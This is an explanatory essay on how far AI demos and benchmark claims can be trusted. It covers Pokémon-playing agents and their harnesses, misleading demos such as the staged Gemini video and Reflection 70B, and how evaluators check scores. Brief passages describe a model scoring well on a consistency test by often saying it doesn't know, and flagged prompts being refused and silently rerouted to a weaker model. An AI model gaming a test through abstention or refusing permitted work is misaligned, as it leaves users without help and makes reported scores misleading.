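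This test can only measure the difference between two players in the same harness, or between two harnesses with the same player. It can't divide the credit between the harness and the model, for example by attributing 70% to the harness. If neither can finish the game alone, removing either one reduces the completion rate to zero, so each appears to deserve all the credit.

Nobody appears to have published this test for Jev's Pokémon run. It would cost little with Jev, nothing with random choices, and more with Opus 5. Anyone running it needs their own copy of the game, because Mathiesen's code does not include one.

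An easier check would be to count how often Jev picked the option that a simple rule would have picked, since Mathiesen's stream displays every decision with Jev's odds. If the two agreed 95% of the time, Jev could only have made a difference in the other 5%, though a few of those choices might have been important.

### The closest tests so far

*jevman*, from Opper AI, a company that sells access to AI models, comes close to the right test, though it uses Pac-Man. Six decision models each played 100 games against the same scripted ghosts. At every junction, the program sends the model the maze, and the model chooses a direction. The ranking uses average scores with 95% margins of error and treats models within each other's margins as tied. Outsiders can check the scores because every game can be replayed exactly.

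The published method does not mention a random player, but adding one would be easy. The program accepts moves from any model that can answer a web request, and the code includes a 34-line example. Opper AI also wrote a simple backup rule that chooses a direction when a model takes longer than two seconds. A program that never answered would play the entire game by this rule, and its score would be a useful second baseline.

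Karten and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of language models. They ran a competition in Pokémon Emerald in which players had to reach and defeat the first gym leader as fast as possible. They also tested five leading models in a single harness of their own, which included a route finder and separate agents for battles, puzzles and reviewing past decisions.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader (hours:minutes) |
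|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 0:18 |
| Heatz, the competition winner | 0:40 |
| Average human | 1:22 |
| Best entry that relied on a language model throughout | 1:29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organizers' harness | about 2:24 on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same harness | 6:25 to 20:45 |
| Leading models without a harness | Effectively no progress |

The harness and the model both made a large difference. Without a harness, the models wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. Models in general-purpose programming harnesses, such as Claude Code, also lost track of where they were in the game. Even in the same harness, Claude's fastest run took more than two and a half times as long as Gemini 3 Flash's average.

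Part of that gap comes from thinking speed, because the game kept running while the models decided what to do. Ranking by number of actions instead of time gives a different order. Gemini 3 Flash was faster than Gemini 3 Pro but used more actions. The competition entry that finished in the fewest steps took 649, compared with 1,608 for Heatz, but came fifth by time.

Heatz's entry is also hard to credit to one model. A language model split the task into smaller goals and wrote a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved them with reinforcement learning. The language model contributed a great deal before the timed run and was not needed during it.

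### The streams of 2025

Before this benchmark existed, people mostly compared models by watching them play on Twitch. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, ran Claude Plays Pokémon, and Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, ran Gemini Plays Pokémon. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* compares the two streams. Gemini has taken about 68,000 actions in its current run and Claude 215,000, so Gemini at first seems far ahead.

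The post then shows how differently the two harnesses described the game. Both models were bad at reading the screen, and Gemini got more detailed labels and a small map in text. *The PokeAgent Challenge* lists what each stream's harness supplied in its early version:

| Stream | Information besides the screen image | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Location, walkable squares, the team's condition | Route finder, knowledge base | Written summaries, knowledge base |
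| Gemini | Positions of objects, properties of each square, where the character can walk | Route-finding agent, running code, tools the model makes itself | Notepad, map markers, a mental map |
| GPT | Location, the team's condition, money, colours of squares | Button presses, a small map the model builds | Goal tracker, notepad |

Zhang also changed the harness while Gemini was playing. According to the same post, Zhang's page said in reply to the charge of cheating that the project was still in active development. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it means the run did not test a fixed system. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later described Gemini as the first AI system to complete Pokémon Blue and attributed this partly to repeated improvements by a person, so some of the learning during the run was Zhang's.

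The number of steps is no better as a common measure. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reported that GPT-5 had finished in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier o3, and that Claude and Gemini weren't "even close". But the streams counted steps differently, and a step could be one button press or a whole sequence. When Claude Opus 4.7 beat Pokémon Red, a reader of *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* pointed out that the model could queue longer sequences in one turn than earlier models. The reader suspected that it had needed more button presses to progress, but still considered the win a clear improvement.

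An anonymous experimenter tried a fairer comparison by running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in Hershey's basic harness. The resulting post, *Research Notes*, stresses that the results depend heavily on the harness, which stood out even to someone who expected it.

*Continual Harness* addresses the same problem by having the system improve its own harness. The system starts with almost no help and rewrites its instructions, memory, skills and specialized sub-agents as it plays. On Pokémon Red and Emerald, this closed most of the gap in button presses between a minimal harness and one that experts built by hand. The expert version has a route finder, a damage calculator, a chart of which creatures beat which, and a list of goals, according to Gitpedia's *Continual harness*.

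A harness that a model builds for itself is much better evidence of the model's ability than one a person builds for it. It also depends more on that ability. The smaller Gemini Flash-Lite stalled below 20%, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) interprets as a sign that this approach requires a minimum level of ability.

### Small networks trained on one game

A very small model can finish Pokémon Red with enough training. Pleines and colleagues (2025), in *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play the early part of the game, and members of the team later finished the whole game with a network of under 10 million parameters. The developers deserve part of the credit because they designed the rewards that the network learned from, but the network chose its own moves in a game where random inputs make little progress.

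This is good evidence that a small model can learn a long task, but it isn't evidence that the model could play anything else. The result also makes finishing Pokémon Red weaker evidence of general intelligence in any other system. Jev is almost the reverse case, a general decision model that got much more help during play.

The card game Balatro is a harsher test because a loss sends the player back to the beginning. Roach (2026) reported in *Balatro fan claims they trained Google fruit fly brain simulation* that a fan was using reinforcement learning to teach a simulated fly brain to play, with a 20% success rate so far. A standard game has eight rounds of increasing difficulty. If they were all equally hard, winning one game in five would mean passing each round about 82% of the time, so a 20% win rate in Balatro can be more impressive than finishing a game that allows retries.

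To judge the fly brain's score, readers need to know how many games it played and how an ordinary network of the same size scored after the same training. Four wins in 20 games would fit a true win rate anywhere from about 8% to 42%, and a recording of one win would be even weaker evidence. As with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a comparison with a brain attracts attention but doesn't show that the brain-like part helped.

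### How current models play with less help

The Claude stream has usually given its model less help than rival streams give theirs, which is why *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* calls it the best test of progress in the underlying models. Claude still got a fair amount of help. The basic version of the harness sent it a screenshot and information from the game's memory. According to qingze's *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, the version on the stream added a knowledge base, a second copy of Claude to criticize the first, and various tools. The harness had gained two more tools by the time Opus 4.7 won, so the improvement did not come entirely from the model.

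In June 2026, Anthropic removed much of this help. The launch page for Claude Fable 5 showed the model playing Pokémon from screen images alone. The blogger qingze repeated the experiment and found that Fable 5 played FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, fluently, but also that it had some information about the game in advance. The model wrote down the name of an item, "Oak's Parcel", 141 turns before the game first showed it.

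qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, gives memorized walkthroughs half the credit for that fluency. The exact share is a guess, but a model that remembers a walkthrough has a guide even when its harness doesn't supply one. Jev's guide was at least visible in the code. To take away the remembered one, qingze ran Fable 5 for 2,000 turns in the same harness on a Chinese translation of a Spanish fan-made game, which the model was unlikely to know by heart. This is the video game equivalent of a held-out test.

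Memorizing facts about a game helps a model only up to a point, however. Language models in 2025 had presumably also been trained on plenty of text about Pokémon, and some still spent days lost in a cave. Karten and colleagues argue that knowing facts about the game is very different from using them over thousands of decisions. Smaller and open models lagged behind. *The PokeAgent Challenge* reports that, as of March 2026, no open-source model had finished a full Pokémon game, even with a harness.

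### What these runs are good for

The best defence of a run like Mathiesen's is that it tests a whole system, which is what people use. A company that buys Jev will also put it inside a program, give it a list of options and perhaps call a larger model when it gets stuck. Mathiesen showed that many small judgments, combined in ordinary code as TypeSafe recommends, can keep working throughout a long game, which thirty poker decisions on a single flop could not have shown. Someone deciding whether to build a similar system may not care which part produced the result, as long as they can afford all of them.

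Someone deciding whether to pay for Jev needs to know whether a fixed rule would do as well in its place. If it would, the buyer could keep the program and drop the model.

Long public runs also show failures that don't appear in a benchmark score. For more than a year, viewers watched Claude get lost, forget what it had tried and repeat itself. Karten and colleagues describe models that "panic" after a small mistake in battle and lose games they could still have won, and others that keep switching goals or stick to a bad plan. Most mathematics and programming tests consist of separate questions, so one mistake doesn't affect the next answer and these problems don't appear. A live stream is also harder to edit than a recording, although viewers can't tell how many attempts came before it.

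Games may also measure something that other tests miss. Karten and colleagues compared 16 models' results in Pokémon battles with their scores on 49 standard benchmarks. Two factors explained about 91% of the variation in the standard scores but only 27% of the variation in the battle results. Some of the unexplained variation in battle results may come from noise or the harness, and 16 models is a small sample. Still, several models with excellent standard scores did badly in battle, which a buyer who saw only those scores would not have expected.

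## Which well-known AI demos and launches failed when others checked them?

The code behind Jev's Pokémon run is public, but audiences usually have to wait longer to learn how a demonstration worked. In five well-known cases between 1954 and 2024, people who later checked the demonstration found that it supported a much smaller claim than many had taken from it.

| Case | What many people believed | Kind of failure |
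|---|---|---|
| Georgetown-IBM translation, 1954 | A computer could translate Russian | Chosen inputs |
| Chatbots imitating ChatGPT, 2023 | Small models knew almost as much as ChatGPT | Raters swayed by style |
| Google's Gemini video, 2023 | Gemini could watch a video and chat about it live | Edited presentation |
| Reflection 70B, 2024 | An open model had caught up with the best closed ones | Scores nobody could reproduce |
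| Devin, 2024 | An AI could do a software engineer's job | A working product shown at its best |

Only the imitation chatbots and Reflection 70B were supposed to match larger or more expensive language models, but the developer of a small model can go wrong in any of these ways.

### The Georgetown-IBM translation demonstration

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), describes more than sixty sentences on subjects from chemistry to politics and calls the result "an unqualified success". Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the project, predicted that computers might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three. The *Christian Science Monitor* reported that the machine translated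 two and a half lines a second, but that was the speed of the printer, and each sentence took six or seven seconds to translate.

The program had a dictionary of 250 Russian words, stems and endings, and six rules for choosing between meanings and for reordering, adding or omitting words. Each dictionary entry could carry numerical codes that triggered the rules. For example, the Russian word "o" can mean "about" or "of". To choose between them, the program checked the code on the word before, and the code on "nauka" (science) selected "of".

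In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins worked through the codes and found that many suited only the sentences in the demonstration. The verb "yavlyayetsya" can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose between them by checking an earlier word. The developers had put the code for "appears" on "Vladimir" and the code for "constitutes" on "law", which produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" and "Penal law constitutes an important section of legislation". A sentence meaning "Vladimir is the director" would presumably have become something like "Vladimir appears director". In what Hutchins calls "a bit of trickery", the developers put the code for "constitutes" on "compounds" in a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, although the subject of the verb is "science".

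The developers also avoided most of the hard parts of Russian. Their sentences included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses, and only a few words needed "the", which Russian lacks. The chemistry sentences were more flexible, and with a larger dictionary the program could have translated many more like "TNT is prepared out of coal".

A new team at Georgetown was the first to reject the method, deciding not to continue with the 1954 codes after studying them for a few months. The best-known check came from ALPAC (1966), a committee set up by the American agencies that funded translation research. It examined later systems, not the 1954 program. In one experiment, 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian rated the intelligibility of randomly chosen sentences on a scale from 1 to 9. Three human translations averaged between 7.4 and 8.3, and three machine translations between 4.7 and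 5.7. In a separate study of physics texts, readers of unedited machine translations were 21% slower and scored 29% lower on comprehension than readers of human translations.

ALPAC printed samples from four newer systems, one of which translated the term for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets", beside some of the smooth sentences from the 1954 demonstration. It called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that the comparison was unfair because the newer systems had to translate ordinary scientific text, while the 1954 program only had to translate sentences its developers had prepared. He is right, and for the same reason the demonstration was a poor basis for judging the prospects of machine translation.

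Paul Garvin, the linguist who had worked out the rules, conceded in 1967 that they were severely limited. Each word had at most two possible translations, and the program mostly checked only neighbouring words. But he maintained that the experiment was realistic because any translator has to choose between meanings and rearrange words. Dostert had been fairly modest from the start, calling the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights.

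The demonstration brought Georgetown about $400,000 from the CIA over three years and nearly $1.5 million later, and encouraged other groups in America, Europe and the Soviet Union to start similar work. By ALPAC's count, the US government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related subjects by 1966, though Hutchins estimates that only $12 million to $13 million went to translation research in the United States. The committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation soon, and substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects. Some of the decline had begun earlier, since Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. The demonstration was not good evidence for Dostert's forecast, though the forecast proved more premature than false.

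### The chatbots that imitated ChatGPT

Outsiders could not test the 1954 Georgetown-IBM translation demo with their own sentences. In 2023, raters judged a group of small chatbots on prompts that the developers had kept out of the training data, and still overrated the chatbots.

Several teams had released chatbots, such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala, that cost little to build. The teams trained an open model, such as Meta's LLaMA, to imitate answers that ChatGPT had written, often taken from conversations that users had posted online. Vicuna's developers reported that it had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by the language model GPT-4.

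In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this recipe by training their own imitators, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't show that the imitator was better. If the workers called 40% of the pairs a tie, two equally good models would each get 70%. The result still suggests that the workers saw little difference between the two.

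The researchers then gave the models tests with known answers. The imitators did no better than the models they had started from on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, or on HumanEval, a programming test. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts of the kind found in Wikipedia, they did worse:

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 17 | 20 |
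| Broad set of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. An imitator with 13 billion parameters closed most of the gap with ChatGPT when it trained on the same kind of question, but fell further behind when it trained on ordinary conversations.

The imitators had learned mainly style from the conversations. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time before training on the conversations and 81% after training on the most data, compared with 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Asked how one machine learning method improves on another, the best imitator wrote a neat overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong. A crowd worker without training in the subject would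 have had trouble noticing. GPT-4's ratings favoured the imitators in much the same way, so replacing the human raters with a stronger model did not solve the problem.

The raters were partly right, because the imitators followed instructions far better than their base models, which matters a lot in a chatbot. The two kinds of test also covered partly different tasks, because Gudibande and colleagues had removed programming questions from the human comparison, reasoning that crowd workers could not judge them reliably. The mistake was to treat a preference for a model's answer as evidence that the model knew as much as ChatGPT.

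Seven of the paper's eight authors had also built Koala, and they wrote that the quality of their imitation models' answers had at first surprised them. They advised developers to build better base models, because a larger base model improved the scores much more than extra imitation data did.

The paper's title was too sweeping as a forecast. The paper's results show that imitation works on a narrow task. OpenThinker also made later gains in mathematics by imitating larger models, and those gains held up when outsiders retested them.

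### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023, Google released a video to promote Gemini, its new family of models. In the video, a person and a synthetic voice talked about what a pair of hands was doing, and the model seemed to respond in real time. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* reproduces a December 6 post that recommended the video as the best way to see Gemini's capabilities "in action".

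Google's staff filmed the hands, gave the model still images from the footage, and typed their questions, so no such conversation took place. According to Assembly's *Google Faces Backlash for Fabricating AI Interactivity*, they then picked the best exchanges and edited them together.

Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg, uncovered this without running any tests, by asking Google how it had made the video. Nobody appears to have measured how often Gemini got such questions right. Google did not say how many exchanges it had discarded, so the success rate can't be worked out from the video either.

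The editing hid human help as well as a delay. When a person picks a still image, the model doesn't have to find the moment that matters, as it would in live video. A typed question can also include a hint that viewers never hear. Gemini may have been able to do some of what the video showed without this help, but the video can't establish that.

Google defended the Gemini video. HotHardware's *Google Confirms Its Awesome Gemini AI Demo Was Staged And Explains Why* quotes Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, as saying that "all prompts and outputs in the video are real" and that it was meant to inspire developers. A Google vice president called the video completely real, Fortune (2023) reported. As far as anyone has shown, Gemini did write the answers. But critics objected that the video appeared to show a live spoken conversation, and Google's defence does not address that.

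Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* notes that Google's disclaimer in the video's description mentioned reduced delays and shortened answers, but that a viewer could reasonably conclude the rest was a real interaction, only faster. Google also directed Bloomberg to a web page on how others could interact with Gemini. Most of the press did not think this made up for the video, and coverage shifted from the model to the staging.

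### Reflection 70B

In early September 2024, Matt Shumer, the founder of the start-up OthersideAI, announced Reflection 70B and called it the best open model in the world. He said the 70-billion-parameter model could compete with leading closed systems such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Reflection 70B's developers had trained it to draft an answer, look for mistakes and correct them before finishing. In one of Shumer's examples, the model first named Venus as the planet closest to the sun, then changed its answer to Mercury. Glaive AI supplied artificial training data, and Shumer gave the company much of the credit. The Decoder reported at the time that OthersideAI had used a program to check its data for overlap with the benchmarks. That was a sensible precaution against contamination, but it can't catch a mistake in how a developer runs or scores a test.

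Anyone could download the model, and outsiders who immediately began testing it could not reproduce the scores. Within five days Shumer had apologized, writing "I got ahead of myself", according to IBM, whose AI researchers discussed the affair. One of them, Marina Danilevsky, praised the people who had insisted on seeing the model's parameters and rerunning the tests.

The dispute became more serious when some users suspected that the online version of the model, offered alongside the downloadable one, was really Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Report* (gileneo), a discussion on the model's download page, anonymous users cited answers in which the service seemed to identify itself as Claude, as well as the way it divided text into tokens. Others in the discussion blamed a faulty connection to the model. Either way, good results from the online version would have been weak evidence about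 the downloadable one unless someone could show that the two were the same.

Chaudhary, of Glaive AI, later published a detailed account. He acknowledged that some of the odd behaviour was reproducible but denied that the service had used Claude or filtered Claude's name out of answers, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report*. He also said that the service ran on Glaive's computers and that Shumer had no access to them. An October update to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that Shumer conceded the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported". He kept trying to reproduce the scores.

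Interconnects' *Artifacts Log 4* argued that OpenAI's o1, another model that spends extra computation on reasoning before it answers, had largely validated the technique behind Shumer's model. That counts in favour of letting models check their work, but it doesn't support Shumer's numbers.

### Devin

In March 2024, the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which combines a language model with a code editor, a web browser and a command line so that it can write and run programs. Cognition called it "a tireless, skilled teammate". In one video, Devin completed a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork without human help. The company also reported that Devin had fixed 13.86% of the real software problems it attempted on SWE-bench, about three times as many as earlier systems.

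Few people could use Devin at first, so detailed independent accounts were scarce. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) reported in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* that their company, Answer.AI, gave it 20 tasks from their own work. Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and they judged the other three inconclusive.

| Kind of task | Success | Inconclusive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
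| Research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Devin's successes were useful. It moved data from the note-taking program Notion into a spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of help from the person who had asked for it. But it also spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way the hosting service did not allow. On another task, a team member struggled with Devin's attempts for several hours, gave up, and wrote the feature without it in about 90 minutes.

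All three successes came from the 11 tasks that didn't involve existing code. That could easily be luck, since three successes assigned at random among the 20 tasks would all fall in those 11 about 14% of the time. Husain, Flath and Whitaker found no pattern they could use to predict which tasks would work, and they considered this unpredictability a bigger problem than the failures themselves.

Three successes in 20 tasks are consistent with a true success rate of about 5% to 36%. The team also graded its own results, and three of the failures involved nbdev, a programming tool important at Answer.AI but less familiar elsewhere. But a second trial went about as badly. In *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer at Liquid AI reported one full and one partial success in ten tasks, at a cost of $212.

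Answer.AI's 15% is consistent with Cognition's benchmark score of 13.86%, although the tasks were different and Devin had presumably changed since its launch. Based on that score, people should have expected Devin to fail most of the time. But a video of one completed job is easier to remember than a percentage, and it led many people to expect much more.

In May 2025, Cognition addressed part of the complaint about unpredictable failures by announcing a version of Devin that marks its confidence that it can complete a task as green, yellow or red. The engineer at Liquid AI had become a paying customer by then. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares using Devin to having three to five interns and calls its $500 monthly fee a good investment, but warns that it still fails when a task becomes slightly more complex.

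In September 2026, Devin contributed to a much more impressive result. Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, used it to factor an 862-bit RSA number, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. An RSA number is the product of two large primes, and some encryption is secure only because finding those primes is so hard. Devin adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. Lu's result beat the public record of 829 bits, set in 2020, and was itself beaten 16 days later.

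Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two primes, without having to trust Cognition. But this is one success, chosen by the company that sells Devin, and it is little evidence of how often Devin completes ordinary tasks. It also can't show that the 2024 videos were accurate, because the 2026 version of Devin had more than two years of further development. However, anyone who concluded from Answer.AI's trial that Devin would never do anything difficult would have been wrong.

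### Did the makers mean to mislead?

There is good evidence of deception in a demonstration of another early translation system. In September 1961, a group led by Ariadne Lukjanow, who had recently left the Georgetown project, presented excellent translations from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* at a conference in Teddington, England. The presenters refused every request to try a different Russian text. Hutchins concludes that "there had clearly been deception" and adds that Georgetown had not approved the demonstration.

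Nothing comparable has come to light about the 1954 demonstration. The computer did produce the translations, and IBM disclosed that the program used 250 words and six rules. Dostert wanted to attract funding, and the developers wrote codes to suit particular sentences, so they clearly designed the event to impress. IBM also promised in its release that the six rules would "remain basic" however many others followed. That forecast was wrong, but its failure is not evidence that IBM lied.

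There is no sign that the imitation chatbots' developers meant to mislead anyone. Vicuna's developers named GPT-4 as the judge in the title of their announcement, and Koala's developers helped publish the evidence against their own approach. The evidence on Devin doesn't point to deception either. Cognition chose a flattering example, as most companies do, but it also published a score that implied Devin failed about 86% of the benchmark's tasks.

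The evidence of a deliberate false impression is strongest for the Gemini video. Its makers knew that nobody had spoken to the model and that it had not watched any video, yet they added a voice and presented the exchange as a conversation. Their disclaimer covered the delays and the length of the answers but not the typed questions or the still images. They may have thought of the video as an advertisement and expected viewers to do the same, but they still created the false impression deliberately.

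People still dispute whether Reflection 70B was a fraud or an honest mistake. Shumer admitted that the scores were wrong, which is compatible with a mistake, and most people would not expect someone who had planned a fraud to apologise after five days. If the online service was secretly Claude, somebody must have set it up that way, but the public evidence for this is the service's behaviour, and Chaudhary has denied it. If he is also right that only Glaive had access to the servers, Shumer may not have known what was running on them. Complete server records from that week could settle the question.

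## Who checks these claims, and how far can the checkers be trusted?

Anyone could download Reflection 70B and rerun the tests, so people found within a week that its scores didn't hold up. Few small models attract that much attention. When someone does check a claim, they usually do it in one of four ways.

| Form of check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a downloaded model on the same test | Wrong scores, lucky runs, flattering settings | Contamination, since the questions haven't changed |
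| Hidden test set | Contamination, tuning to the public questions | Flaws in questions that outsiders can't read |
| Benchmark that an evaluator builds and runs | Different conditions for different models | The evaluator's own mistakes and preferences |
| Public leaderboard | Rivals that an announcement left out | Errors in scores that developers supplied themselves |

Leaderboards differ greatly in how much they check. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes a system that automatically gathers scores from models' own pages and records every later change. This makes claims easy to find, but the scores may still come from the models' developers. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard*, which tests data analysis with about 450 questions, puts every new submission on a separate "unvalidated" board.

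Publishing the code behind a test helps only if somebody reads it. *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* examines a table of computer speeds that over 5,000 GitHub users had starred. The table gives 20 nanoseconds for fetching data from memory, when a programmer would expect about 100. The test program ran several fetches at once and divided the total time by their number, so it didn't measure the delay of a single fetch.

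### Epoch AI's rerun of GPQA-Diamond

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared developers' reported scores on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, with scores from its own runs. The comparison covered eight models released between 2023 and 2025, the best Epoch AI had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error |
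|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each gap by its standard error and set 1.96 as the threshold for significance. No ratio exceeded 1.0, and Epoch concluded that "systematic over-estimation is rare".

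That is good evidence against large exaggerations but weak evidence against small ones. Under this test, a developer could have added 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, without being caught. The standard errors are about what the usual formula gives for 198 questions, so they seem to include the chance variation from which questions are on the test. Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so that variation largely cancels out when their scores are compared, and a question-by-question comparison could have detected much smaller gaps.

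Six of the eight developers' scores were higher than Epoch's. One of the other two was Mistral's, which was a third party's figure that the company had endorsed, because Mistral had not published its own. Without Mistral, the developers' scores averaged 1.1 points above Epoch's. If each score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be higher one time in 16. Developers may be choosing settings that raise their scores by about a point, but seven models are too few to be sure.

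This reassuring result shouldn't be extended to small models. The eight models tested are all flagships from well-known companies, which can expect outsiders to rerun their tests. The developers of the Open-RS models, who reported gains that later retests didn't find, had less reason to expect that. Epoch also reused public questions, so a model that had memorized the answers would have scored just as well in both runs. GPQA-Diamond also matters less than it did. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it under "legacy evaluations", together with MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and the 2025 AIME.

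### How ARC Prize verifies a score

ARC Prize divides its evaluation puzzles into three sets. Anyone can download the public ones, so the foundation treats scores on them as self-reported. It uses semi-private puzzles to check systems such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. They are only semi-private because testing a company's hosted model means sending the questions to the company's servers. The fully private puzzles are for the annual contest, in which entries run without internet access.

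The foundation also limits spending. Contest entries get 12 hours of computing, and in 2025 the main leaderboard showed only systems that had cost less than $10,000 to run. Without such limits, a developer could raise its score by paying for thousands of attempts at each puzzle. In November 2025 ARC Prize announced a formal verification programme, ARC Prize Verified.

A time limit can distort a result too. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) gave programming agents a time limit, and 22 of the 81 runs that hit it had already produced a working fix. Whether those runs count as successes depends on how long the user would have waited.

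### Public questions leak, and outsiders can't inspect private ones

When an evaluator publishes its test questions, anyone can check them for mistakes, but developers can also train models on them. Keeping the questions private prevents that, but then readers have to trust that the evaluator's answers are right and that the tasks don't favour one kind of model.

The Jev Decision Index is an unofficial leaderboard for open imitations of Jev, run by apolinário, an engineer at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리*, in early October the index used public scoring code to score 70 models on the same 38 benchmarks. Jev led with 57.91, less than half a point ahead of the best open model.

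Two weeks later, The Stochastic Parrot's *Jev Decision Index* (2026) reported that public benchmarks now made up only 20% of the leaderboard's full score. The other 80% came from private tests of the same skills (50%) and private tasks from new fields (30%), both of which only the maintainers could run. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run news site, and the 80% figure remains unconfirmed.

If the figures are right, private testing changed the ranking moderately. The public-only and full rankings had the same leader and shared seven of their top ten. The median model moved six places out of 174, and one moved 35. Jev was 20th on the public tests but 13th overall. It may have ranked higher overall because some imitators had tuned their models to the public tests, which Jev's developers had less reason to do. But many models had nearly equal scores, so a small change in score could also have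 moved Jev several places.

Comparing the two rankings lets outsiders partly check questions they can't see. If the private tests had produced a completely different order, the difference would have needed an explanation. Close agreement is less informative, because the public tests are part of the full score and private tests can have the same flaws.

Evaluators can also publish a sample of their test cases. *The AI Productivity Index* (2025), which tests tasks from banking, consulting, law and medicine, keeps 400 cases private and publishes another 100. Readers can judge the quality of the published cases, and a model that did much better on those than on the private ones would arouse suspicion.

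Arjmandi keeps the tasks private but released the grading program and summary results. The September version of the paper corrects cost figures from the August version, which were wrong because of a fault in the study's usage records. The correction is to Arjmandi's credit, but the error shows that even a well-meaning checker can publish wrong figures. Private tests are also often small because private tasks are expensive to write. With 80 tasks, Arjmandi could say only that Anthropic's own harness changed Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by between −10 and +7.5 points compared with a neutral one.

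### How a scoring formula can decide first place

In November, Artificial Analysis raised the private share of its index of decision models from 25% to 45%, partly to prevent gaming. It also changed the score. If a model gives its chosen answer a probability p, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it earns:

score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

A right answer given with a probability of 0.9 earns 99.5 points. A wrong answer earns 9.5 points at that probability but 37.5 at 0.5, so the formula penalizes confident mistakes. This suits customers who act on confident answers and pass the rest to a person. GLiDE was slightly more accurate than Drex Max, 60 to 58, but Drex Max took first place because the formula also counts confidence.

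The choice of scoring rule matters as much. One private test asks 15 questions about each document and counts the document as passed only if the model gets all 15 right. Drex Max answers 97% of the questions correctly and Claude Haiku 5.5 answers 99%, but Drex Max passes 63% of the documents and Claude Haiku 5.5 passes 92%. This rule suits a company that files whole invoices but is too strict for one that needs a single fact from each.

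Another test in the index measures whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes. Mammoth 27B has the top score. Artificial Analysis explains that Baseten's models, including Mammoth, do well because they often and consistently say they don't know. A model can therefore score well on this test without answering the questions, just as an empty response could pass some of the airline tasks.

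### When evaluators couldn't tell which model had answered

In June 2026, evaluators could not fully test Claude Fable 5, a large model from Anthropic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic screened every prompt for sensitive subjects, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Evaluators using the developer interface got a refusal for each flagged prompt, but could choose to retry it on the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts automatically, and only a separate log recorded the switch.

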